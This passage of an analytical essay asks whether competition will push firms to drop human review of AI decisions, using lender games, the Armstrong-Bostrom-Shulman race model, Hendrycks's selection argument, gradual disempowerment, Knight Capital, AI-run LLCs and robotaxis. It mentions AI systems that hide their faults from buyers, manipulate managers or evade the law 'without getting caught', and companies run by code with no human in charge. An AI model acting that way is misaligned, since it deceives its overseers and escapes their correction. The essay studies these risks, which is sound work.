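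Anthropic combines several of these methods in Claude Code. Its check examines every action that the user's rules haven't already settled. It is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code can't make progress, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

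## What kind of competition the argument needs

Even a monopolist might drop human review to save money, but the early writers thought competition would push firms to drop it even when their managers wanted to keep it. Competition could do this in at least three ways, and each needs different conditions.

### Selection, anticipation and races

*Selection* drives out firms with costlier practices, whatever their managers believe about those practices. Lenders that keep loan officers for human review earn less than lenders that don't, and over the years they shrink or close while the others grow.

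The argument holds only if profit margins are thin. Suppose review costs a lender $5 more per loan than it saves. A lender that would earn $200 per loan without review can keep paying for it as long as its owners like. One that would earn $4 without review loses $1 on every loan and will eventually run out of money.

Selection also requires that mistakes ruin careless firms less often than careful firms go bankrupt. Suppose the careful lenders, which employ reviewers, run out of money after five years, and a lender without reviewers has a 5% chance each year of making a ruinous mistake. About 77% of the careless lenders will outlast the careful ones. If the yearly chance is 30%, only about 17% will last that long, and the careful lenders may survive by taking over the failed lenders' customers. If it is 1%, about 95% will outlast the careful lenders, even though about two in five of all the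 careless lenders will be ruined within fifty years. Selection can therefore remove a practice that would have paid for itself in the long run.

*Anticipation* works through managers' fear of being overtaken, before any firm has failed. A belief is enough, even if it is false. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of AI risk scenarios, recalls Robert Merton's example of customers who wrongly believe that their bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and it fails. Something similar could happen to lenders. If each expects the others to start answering applicants instantly, and drops its reviewers to avoid being last, borrowers will get used to instant answers. A lender that still takes an hour will then really lose business.

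In a *winner-take-all race*, the first or best competitor gains nearly everything, which requires a prize that latecomers can't share. The underpriced stock that the faster trading program buys is a small example. The market for personal loans as a whole doesn't qualify, because twenty lenders can all make money in it for decades.

The early writers rarely said which of these kinds of competition they meant. Gwern's claim that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools is mainly about selection. Sotala's 2016 claim that a company will want its AIs to be smarter and more autonomous than its competitors' is about anticipation. His later phrase "race to the bottom of human control" is also about anticipation, despite the word "race", because the companies he describes aren't competing for a single prize. Omohundro's traders and auction bidders do compete in races, though each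 is tiny. Miller's AGI developers are in a single enormous race, but Miller also relies on what each developer expects the others to do.

Sotala and Yampolskiy used two kinds of competition. The first is closest to anticipation, because owners match the autonomous systems of a rival that is still in business. The second, in their worry about AGIs unburdened by human values, is selection among the AGIs rather than among the firms that own them.

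Evidence about one kind of competition may be irrelevant to another, so it matters which kind a writer has in mind. If no company has ever gone bankrupt because it kept its reviewers, that is evidence against selection among firms but hardly any against anticipation.

### A game between two lenders

A simple game shows how competition can lead two firms to a result that neither wants. Two lenders each decide whether to keep human review or cut it. The numbers are invented yearly profits in millions of dollars.

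| | Lender B keeps review | Lender B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender A keeps review** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Lender A cuts review** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If only one of two lenders cuts review by loan officers, it saves their wages and attracts customers who want a quick answer. If both cut it, neither takes customers from the other. They lower their prices to compete, and both pay for errors that an officer would have caught.

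Lender A earns more by cutting review whatever Lender B does. If B keeps review, A earns 14 instead of 10, and if B cuts it, A earns 7 instead of 4. Game theorists say that cutting *dominates* keeping. The same is true for B, so both cut review and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is probably what most writers mean when they say that firms will have no choice.

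The result depends on the numbers. Suppose a lender that cuts review also loses an average of 5 a year from failures that the table leaves out, such as a large fraud. A lender that cuts review while its rival keeps it now earns 9, and if both cut it, they earn 2 each. Lender A then does better by keeping review whatever B does, earning 10 instead of 9 if B keeps review and 4 instead of 2 if B cuts it. The lenders compete as hard as before, but competition no longer pushes them to cut review.

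If the expected loss is between 3 and 4, one lender will probably cut review and the other will keep it. At 3.5, a lender that cuts review alone earns 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it would earn by keeping it. But a lender whose rival has already cut review earns 4 by keeping it and only 3.5 by cutting it. Competition can therefore leave a market divided, so the fact that some firms have given their AI systems autonomy doesn't show that the rest will follow.

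In the original game, neither lender needs to guess what the other will do, because cutting pays in either case. Anticipation is easier to see in a game where the guess matters. Suppose a lender that cuts review alone earns 9, perhaps because some borrowers distrust a fully automated lender while another kind is available, and leave the other payoffs as they were in the table. Each lender now prefers to keep review if the other keeps it, and to cut it if the other cuts it. If p is the chance that the rival will cut, a lender should cut review when

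9(1 − p) + 7p > 10(1 − p) + 4p

which is true whenever p is more than one in four. Both lenders would be happiest if both kept review, and neither can gain by cutting it alone. Yet each will cut it if it thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will. A boastful press release or a rumour could be enough to produce that belief, and once both lenders have acted on it, it will look as if they were right.

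Real lenders also make this choice repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lender that cuts review gains 4 in the first year, but if its rival responds by cutting review for good, it loses 3 in every later year. Two lenders could both keep review to avoid that loss, provided each values next year's profit at 4/7 (about 57%) or more of this year's. Each also has to find out fairly soon when the other has stopped reviewing, which could be hard, because a borrower can't tell from an approval whether an officer read the file. With a hundred lenders instead of two, a small lender might reasonably expect that nobody would respond if it cut review.

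The game counts only the lenders' profits. If both lenders cut review and lower their prices, borrowers may be better off. A prisoner's dilemma between firms is often good for everyone else. To show that the outcome is bad for society, we would also have to show that the uncaught errors do more harm than the lower prices do good.

### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the best-known formal model of competition from this period in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They model several teams racing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful.

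Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

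Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
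- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The formula shows what makes the race dangerous. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with μ, because when teams differ greatly in capability, skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins.

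With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 20%. With two teams, there is no risk even at an enmity of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas when the enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

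| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know least about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, since it will probably lose if it takes full precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose it is ahead of the second team by 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If it chooses a safety level above 0.3, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions, and would gain by doing so. The leader therefore settles for 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

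More teams don't always make the race more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The deliberately simple model assumes that all teams dislike each other equally and that nobody can sign an agreement, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams for this reason. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish test results for their models and can compare themselves with their rivals, so they may have moved toward the more dangerous cases.

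### Building AI and using it

The economic argument is usually about firms that use AI, and most of the model's assumptions are false for them. The model's teams compete once for a single prize, while a lender, for example, competes for thousands of applicants every week and can recover from a bad month. If a rival succeeds, a team can end up with nothing, but a lender usually loses only part of its business.

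If a rival's success takes away only a tenth of what a firm would otherwise have had, the enmity in the model is 0.1. With μ at 2 and nobody's capability known, the teams take full precautions unless there are more than twenty of them. So even in a model built to describe a race, weak rivalry reduces precautions only when there are many competitors.

The model also differs from a market in whom a failure harms. In the model, a disaster harms all the teams equally, whoever causes it, so a careful team gains nothing from its caution when another team fails. But when a lender ruins itself by approving thousands of fraudulent loans, its competitors usually benefit, since they can take over its honest customers. A careful lender may therefore have good reason to wait for a careless one to fail. The exception is a failure that makes borrowers or investors distrust the whole industry, which hurts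 careful lenders too.

The difference also affects what counts as a precaution. A developer that skips safety tests may finish its model sooner, but we can't infer from this whether its customers will let the model act without approval. Pressure on developers could still affect those customers indirectly, for instance if a developer in a hurry sells a system that works well on its own but makes human review awkward.

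A change to Anthropic's safety policy is some evidence that anticipation affects developers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling models that might be dangerous, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

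No rival had to drive Anthropic out of business for this to happen. The new condition is about what competitors would do during a pause. It resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know each other's capabilities, in which the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. It also resembles Miller's argument about AGI developers. But a single company's decision can't show how common this reasoning is, and a company may have several reasons for changing a policy. The pledge was also about whether to develop more powerful models, not how much human review Anthropic or its customers apply to the models they already use.

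### Customers who want the check

Competition pushes firms to give customers what they want, so its effect on review depends partly on whether customers want the review. Vehicle inspections are a good example outside AI, because the same garage may carry out two kinds.

In some places, drivers must have their car's exhaust tested and can choose which garage does it. The driver pays and usually just wants the car to pass, while the pollution from a faulty car mostly affects other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The garages may also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that competition caused all the leniency. Still, the economic argument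 depends on this loss of customers, and the early writers on AI gave no comparable evidence for it.

Now suppose someone pays the same garage to inspect a used car before buying it. This customer wants to hear about every fault. A mechanic who misses a cracked engine block may get a bad reputation, and a garage with stricter mechanics can charge more. Competition between garages should then improve inspections, at least if customers can eventually tell good inspections from bad ones.

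A lender has both kinds of customer. Most of its borrowers want a quick yes, like drivers who need their exhaust tested. Any investors who buy its loans are more like people buying a used car, because they will lose money on loans that should never have been made. Suppose that in the original two-lender game, investors pay extra for reviewed loans, which adds 5 to the profit of any lender that keeps review. A lender that keeps review then earns 15 if its rival does too, and 9 if its rival cuts it. Cutting review would earn 14 or 7, so keeping it now dominates. The extra payment affects the lenders' choice in the same way as a loss of 5 for cutting review.

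Investors will keep paying extra only if they can tell which loans an officer has really reviewed. A lender could promise review and then have officers approve each file in ten seconds, which would satisfy an investor who checks only for signatures. The investor could instead have its own staff reread a sample of files, or require the lender to buy back any loan with a fault that an officer should have seen. Otherwise lenders will compete to look careful, which they can do most cheaply by having officers barely read the files.

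The early writers took most of their examples from trading and war, where no counterparty or enemy wants you to review your decisions, so they had little reason to consider customers who would pay for review. Such customers probably won't preserve review where the delay costs more than they will pay, but they show that competition can push firms toward review as well as away from it.

### Selection among AI systems

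*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, made the argument from selection far more explicit. Hendrycks tells a hypothetical story in which companies at first check their AI systems' work carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they remove the oversight for efficiency. They then give the systems broader tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to their competitors.

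Companies might plausibly remove oversight after a system builds up a clean record, but they may be wrong to conclude that the system is safe. If a system makes a ruinous mistake about once every ten years, roughly nine years in ten will pass without one. A clean record shows that the system doesn't make frequent errors, but it is weak evidence about the rare errors that matter most. The record may also be clean because the people checking the system had stopped paying attention.

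Hendrycks then moves from competition among companies to competition among AI systems. He uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ from one another (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions involves genes or biology. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, since companies use many different systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

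Suppose half of all lenders use a credit system that works without an officer's approval, and the other half use one that requires it. If lenders adopt the first kind 10% more often with each new generation of software, its share rises from 50% to about 52% after one generation and 72% after ten. The gain accumulates only because each generation resembles the last.

This changes the premise, because no lender has to go bankrupt. A lender can survive by replacing its software, so selection among AI systems doesn't require thin profit margins. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Microsoft survived, and its new browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

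Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI systems will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes do better. A system deeply involved in a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats much of this argument and presents it as a continuation of the pressure on firms to replace people and reduce oversight.

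Hendrycks cites the history of AI research as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, in which a system learns from large amounts of data and even its makers don't fully understand how it reaches its answers. Developers did give up a safety property for better performance, but that property was people's ability to understand the system. A firm can still require approval for the decisions of a system it doesn't understand. The lender's officer doesn't need to know how the credit system works to notice that an applicant's payslip is forged.

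The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are only minimum conditions. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Developers copy ideas from unrelated systems, while animals inherit most traits from their parents. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch. Above all, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this with the breeding of domestic animals, where people can select for obedience and against aggression. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

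The comparison with breeding is a strong reply to the claim about selfishness, at least for traits that buyers can see. A lender won't knowingly buy a credit system that manipulates its managers. Hendrycks could answer that buyers select for systems that appear useful, so a system that hides its faults well may do better than an honest one. How serious this problem is depends on how well firms can test what they buy. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that disputes his and Friederich's view. He has published a response to it.

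But even if Boudry and Friederich are right, firms may stop having humans review AI decisions. A lender is more likely to let a system act alone if it is obedient and reliable, so people might breed very tame AI systems and then stop watching them. The case for domestication therefore supports the claim that autonomy would be less dangerous, but it does little to weaken the prediction that firms will grant it.

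### Pressure from governments and culture

A more recent version of the argument extends the pressure beyond the market. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI suddenly seizing control. As AI replaces human work and thought in these areas, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

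In the early versions of the argument, a company feels pressure mainly from its rivals, and a government might step in from outside. Kulveit and colleagues think that each part of society can weaken the others, and the blogger thezvi agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so obtain policies that make them richer still. Governments also compete with one another. Thezvi thinks that stopping companies and nations from using AI would be much harder than stopping developers from improving it, because far more people would have to cooperate.

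If this is right, a lender could feel pressure to drop human review even without a faster competitor. The government might want quick automated lending to help the economy grow, and borrowers might come to see human officers as slow and biased. But the claim also becomes harder to test, because so many things could count as pressure.

Jedlička objects that in this account every change makes the next loss of human influence more likely, and nothing counteracts this. He thinks that people would notice what was happening, disagree about what it meant, and organise against it. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. In the lender's case, rejected applicants might campaign for a right to have a person review their applications, or loan officers might go on strike. Jedlička offers historical comparisons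 mainly to show that opposition can reverse such changes. He doesn't show that it would be strong enough to preserve human control, and he expects some of the resulting conflicts to be seriously disruptive themselves.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, asks how strong the pressure to compete would be compared with people's interest in keeping control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders might coordinate. They would face the same choice many times, as in the repeated game between two lenders, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. The notes conclude that a few people might end up with far too much power, but that everyone losing power is much less likely unless the AI systems themselves pursue the wrong goals.

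According to the same notes, an owner could compete by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible with no oversight, and still own the money. The writer is therefore willing to accept nearly everything the early writers predicted about human review, but disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what would follow. An owner who approves none of a company's decisions may still choose what to do with its profits, provided that the systems do what the owner wants. This condition matters because, without review, the owner has fewer ways to find out whether it is met.

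A thought experiment from the debate over gradual disempowerment shows where the two sides disagree. Two groups of people compete with the help of AI. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that the people must stay in charge. The first group's AI has more options, but whether this ensures victory depends on whether staying in charge sets the second group back once or continually.

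Suppose the groups start out equal. If the second group loses 10% of its resources making sure its AI is trustworthy, and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps about 47% of their combined resources indefinitely. If it instead grows by 8% a year while the first group grows by 10%, the first group is twice as large after 38 years and about six times as large after a century. Requiring human approval of every decision slows growth continually, since a firm has to pay its reviewers and wait for them every day. Testing a system thoroughly before giving it autonomy is closer to a one-time loss, though a firm that keeps installing new systems will have to keep testing them.

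## Failures and rules as limits on the trend

A company that drops human review may save money until its AI system makes a ruinous mistake, and a government may forbid companies to drop review. Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument holds only if neither possibility deters many owners of AI systems. They say little in their survey about whether accidents would deter firms. Sotala discussed accidents in his 2016 blog series, and both accidents and rules in his 2018 chapter.

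### Why start-ups might take the risk

Sotala thinks malfunctions would deter established companies more than start-ups because established companies have more to lose. He expects start-ups to invest in autonomous AI to outcompete them. In the 2018 chapter, he adds that if AI-run companies succeeded, older companies would come under pressure to hand over control as well.

Suppose an online lender can add $100,000 to its yearly profit by giving its AI system autonomy, but doing so carries a 5% chance each year of a $10 million loss, perhaps because fraudsters learn to fool the system. A lender worth $100 million would have an expected loss of $500,000 a year, five times what it gains, so it keeps its loan officers. A start-up with only $500,000 can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is 5% of $500,000, or $25,000, which leaves an expected gain of $75,000, so it accepts the risk.

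The start-up's system is just as dangerous as the large lender's. If the disaster happens, the start-up goes bankrupt, and its creditors and the investors who bought its loans bear the other $9.5 million. That is an expected external cost of $475,000 a year, for a private gain of $75,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment can't take money that the loser doesn't have. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care.

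With these figures, a lender accepts the risk only if it is worth less than $2 million. This is a problem for Sotala's account, because a successful start-up will eventually be worth more than that and should then want its own loan officers. It might not hire them, since by then it may have built its whole business around instant answers. But the incentive he describes is strongest in companies that are too small to threaten anyone. The large lender would be $400,000 a year worse off with an autonomous system, so it should copy the start-ups only if doing so would win back more than that in profits lost to them.

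Larger investors can get around this difficulty. A venture capital fund that owned a hundred such start-ups would expect about five to fail each year and would still gain $7.5 million. The large lender could also move its automated lending into a subsidiary with only $500,000 of its own. Limited liability normally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, though courts sometimes make exceptions, and it doesn't protect the parent's reputation.

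A government could remove the incentive by making every lender insure against the full $10 million. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $500,000 a year, so the start-up would no longer gain by taking the risk. Minimum capital requirements, which banks already face, work in a similar way. Sotala's argument is therefore most convincing in lightly regulated businesses, where a small firm can buy a powerful system without having to show how it would pay for the damage.

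### Knight Capital

Sotala cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault, to show that the threat of large losses doesn't stop companies from relying on AI. He expects small companies to take such risks, but Knight had been in business since 1995 and handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. If the example shows anything about who takes these risks, it shows that an established company did.

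The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described an incomplete software update at Knight Capital in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for its router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers.

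The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders triggered it. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and it never retested the function. As a result, the function kept buying and selling after orders were complete. The router made four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The $440 million that Sotala mentions is the loss Knight first announced, as ABI's *Knight Capital Reaches Rescue Deal with Investor Group* reports.

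Knight's staff were supervising the system all morning and could intervene. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails weren't designed as warnings and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw the unwanted shares piling up on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the firm's limits or raise automatic alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

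Nobody could have approved four million trades by hand, but a second technician could have checked one installation, and the SEC thought this could have prevented the event. By the rule for when review pays, a $200 check would have been worth doing even with a one in 2.3 million chance of preventing a $460 million loss. Competitive pressure to cut costs can hardly explain why Knight didn't do it.

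More likely, nobody had thought about the risk. Knight's compliance reviews never covered the possibility that the router might malfunction. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask more generally whether it could stop mistaken orders. In the start-up example, both lenders know that the chance of disaster is 5%. Knight's case suggests that an established company may take a risk it would have declined if its managers had noticed it.

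Knight's owners lost heavily. Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press (2012), and a group of investors supplied $400 million in return for securities convertible into 73% of the company. Knight also wrote off $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position. Customers pulled back quickly, at least at first. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reports that trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-frequency traders, fell by 44% in August. The SEC's penalty was small by comparison, at $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

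In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm that had helped to rescue it, and Virtu, another electronic trading firm, bought the combined company in 2017. So the failure ended Knight's independence, but automated trading continued at other firms. This supports Sotala's conclusion that even a spectacular loss won't make an industry give up autonomy, but not his reason, which was that start-ups would lead the way. The loss also fell mostly on Knight's own shareholders, so it wasn't a case of the judgment-proof problem. And unlike a modern AI system, the faulty function was old code following fixed instructions.

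### Companies that nobody owns

In the 2018 chapter, Sotala presents an extreme version of the start-up argument. Someone could develop several AI systems, give each a little money and have each run its own company. The founder would risk only the initial money. Sotala relies on two law professors, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, who had argued that American law already allows a company to have no human in charge.

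The technique comes from Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, an essay that first appeared in 2015. It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs largely as they like through a private contract called an operating agreement. It has four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
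2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

If this works, the program can own property, sign contracts and sue people through the company. The program doesn't have to be very intelligent. One that resells cloud computing would be enough, provided the company can hire a lawyer when somebody sues it.

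The main legal objection, from Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), concerns the fourth step. Scherer argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC, and points to New York's statute, which defines one as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern, who describes this objection in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), replies that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions, and that New York's own law lets an LLC survive for a time without members in some situations. Virginia allows an LLC to start with none. Minnesota's law dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, but only as a default rule.

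Bayern thinks Scherer's real objection is that courts would find the idea too outlandish to allow. He therefore offers a second method. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company now has a member, as the definition requires, but there is still no person in charge. He adds that only one state has to permit this, since the others leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. Both men are predicting what courts would do. Bayern's reading of the statutes seems stronger, but judges who dislike a result can find new grounds for rejecting it.

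LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's reading and finds it alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because they have no body for the police to arrest. He also doubts that governments could stop them, because American states don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can escape one state's rules by moving its registration to another. Several states have done the opposite of what he wants and changed their business law to accommodate companies run entirely by code (Reyes 2021).

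Bayern's technique fits the economic argument awkwardly, though, because a founder who withdraws from a company also gives up any claim to its profits. Sotala says a person could risk a small sum setting up such companies in return for whatever profits the companies earned, but under the four steps the profits would stay in the company. Although the founder could get some of them by lending the company money or charging it for software, it would be simpler to keep the shares and let the AI run everything.

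Arbel (2026) proposes a company of this kind, the "A-corp", which people own and AIs run. The company would own the computing power and other resources its AIs need for their goals, so the AIs would have a reason to avoid lawsuits in which it might lose them. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so an A-corp with $500,000 has the same reason as the start-up lender to gamble with $10 million of other people's money.

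Bayern acknowledges that an AI-run lender would still need a licence and have to obey lending laws. Company law may allow a business to have no human manager, but if another law requires a person to decide on loans, the company has to find one.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a better test of Sotala's prediction than Knight does, because several companies have publicly removed human supervisors from a dangerous product. A safety driver in a self-driving car watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. The driver doesn't approve each turn, so this is supervision on the loop. From Sotala's argument, we would expect start-ups to remove these drivers first and established companies to follow reluctantly.

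Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the first to do so. It tested cars in Arizona with nobody at the wheel in 2017 and opened the service to the public in 2020. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, and Cruise began offering the public driverless rides in San Francisco in early 2022. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026.

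Companies with a great deal to lose led the way with driverless cars, probably because developing one costs billions of dollars, which a company poor enough to be judgment-proof can't afford. His argument fits better where a start-up can buy the technology cheaply, as the lender can.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding part of the video of the incident. Within days, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. It returned to the roads in 2024 with safety drivers back in the cars. That December, General Motors stopped funding the service,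 on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Cruise restored human supervision after a failure, which neither Knight nor its rivals had done. But other robotaxi companies didn't follow. Waymo kept carrying passengers without safety drivers and expanded to more cities, and Tesla began removing its safety monitors about a year after General Motors gave up on robotaxis. Waymo may have had a good reason to continue, since its researchers have reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. If they are right, a safety driver would catch few of the system's errors and might introduce new ones.

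A safety driver doesn't guarantee much protection either. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Uber sold its self-driving division two years later.

Cars with no one in the driver's seat can still rely on human help. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about one and a half workers for every car, and that staff had to assist a car every 2.5 to 5 miles. At that stage, Cruise had moved much of its human labour out of the car but had reduced it only slightly. Waymo's cars can also contact remote staff for advice in confusing situations. The car's software then determines when a person is needed, much like a lending system that refers uncertain cases to an officer.

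Rules affected the timing more visibly than accidents did. California requires a permit to operate without a safety driver, and Tesla had no such permit in early 2026. Its passengers around San Francisco still rode with a person in the driver's seat, while some in Austin did not. Tesla faced the same competitors and had much the same technology in both places.

### The race to the bottom of human control

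Sotala warns of a "race to the bottom of human control", but only "absent sufficient regulation". He compares this race to the way governments cut taxes or relax rules to keep businesses from leaving. His condition matters because enough regulation could stop the race. In the game between two lenders, a fine of more than $4 million a year for cutting review would make both of them keep it. The race among firms can continue only if governments fail to act, so the important question is whether governments are also competing with each other.

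Research on taxes gives the comparison some support. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) found that rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s set their rates partly in response to one another's, mostly once investors could move money freely across borders. Rates then fell a long way but not to zero, and revenue from corporate taxes held up better, partly because governments also cut back deductions. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15%. The agreement shows that governments can stop a race to cut rates, though in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main provisions.

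But a large market can raise standards elsewhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other places. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell in California, and they then had less reason to oppose similar rules in other markets.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, found a pattern closer to what Sotala feared. Countries tended to weaken their protection of workers when other countries did, more in the enforcement of the laws than in the laws themselves. Enforcement of rules on human review could easily weaken in the same way. A government that wanted to attract lenders could keep its law requiring a loan officer to decide, but never check whether the officers read the files.

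The closest parallel may be the competition between American states to register companies and collect the fees. LoPucki notes that most legal scholars approve of this competition, and that Roberta Romano of Yale called it the "genius of American corporate law". She argues that states have to offer laws that investors like. LoPucki replies that if companies don't want to be regulated and can choose their regulator, they will end up with no meaningful regulation.

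Registration is unusually easy to move, because a company can register in Delaware without doing any business there. But most rules about human review would apply where the customers are. A lender that wants borrowers in France has to obey French and European law wherever its head office is, just as Tesla's cars have to obey the law of the state they drive in. I think this makes a full race to the bottom less likely for lending or transport than for taxes. The risk is greater for businesses that operate entirely online and can refuse customers from strict countries.

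### Rules that require a human decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. So a lender can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an officer approve decisions that simply follow the score.

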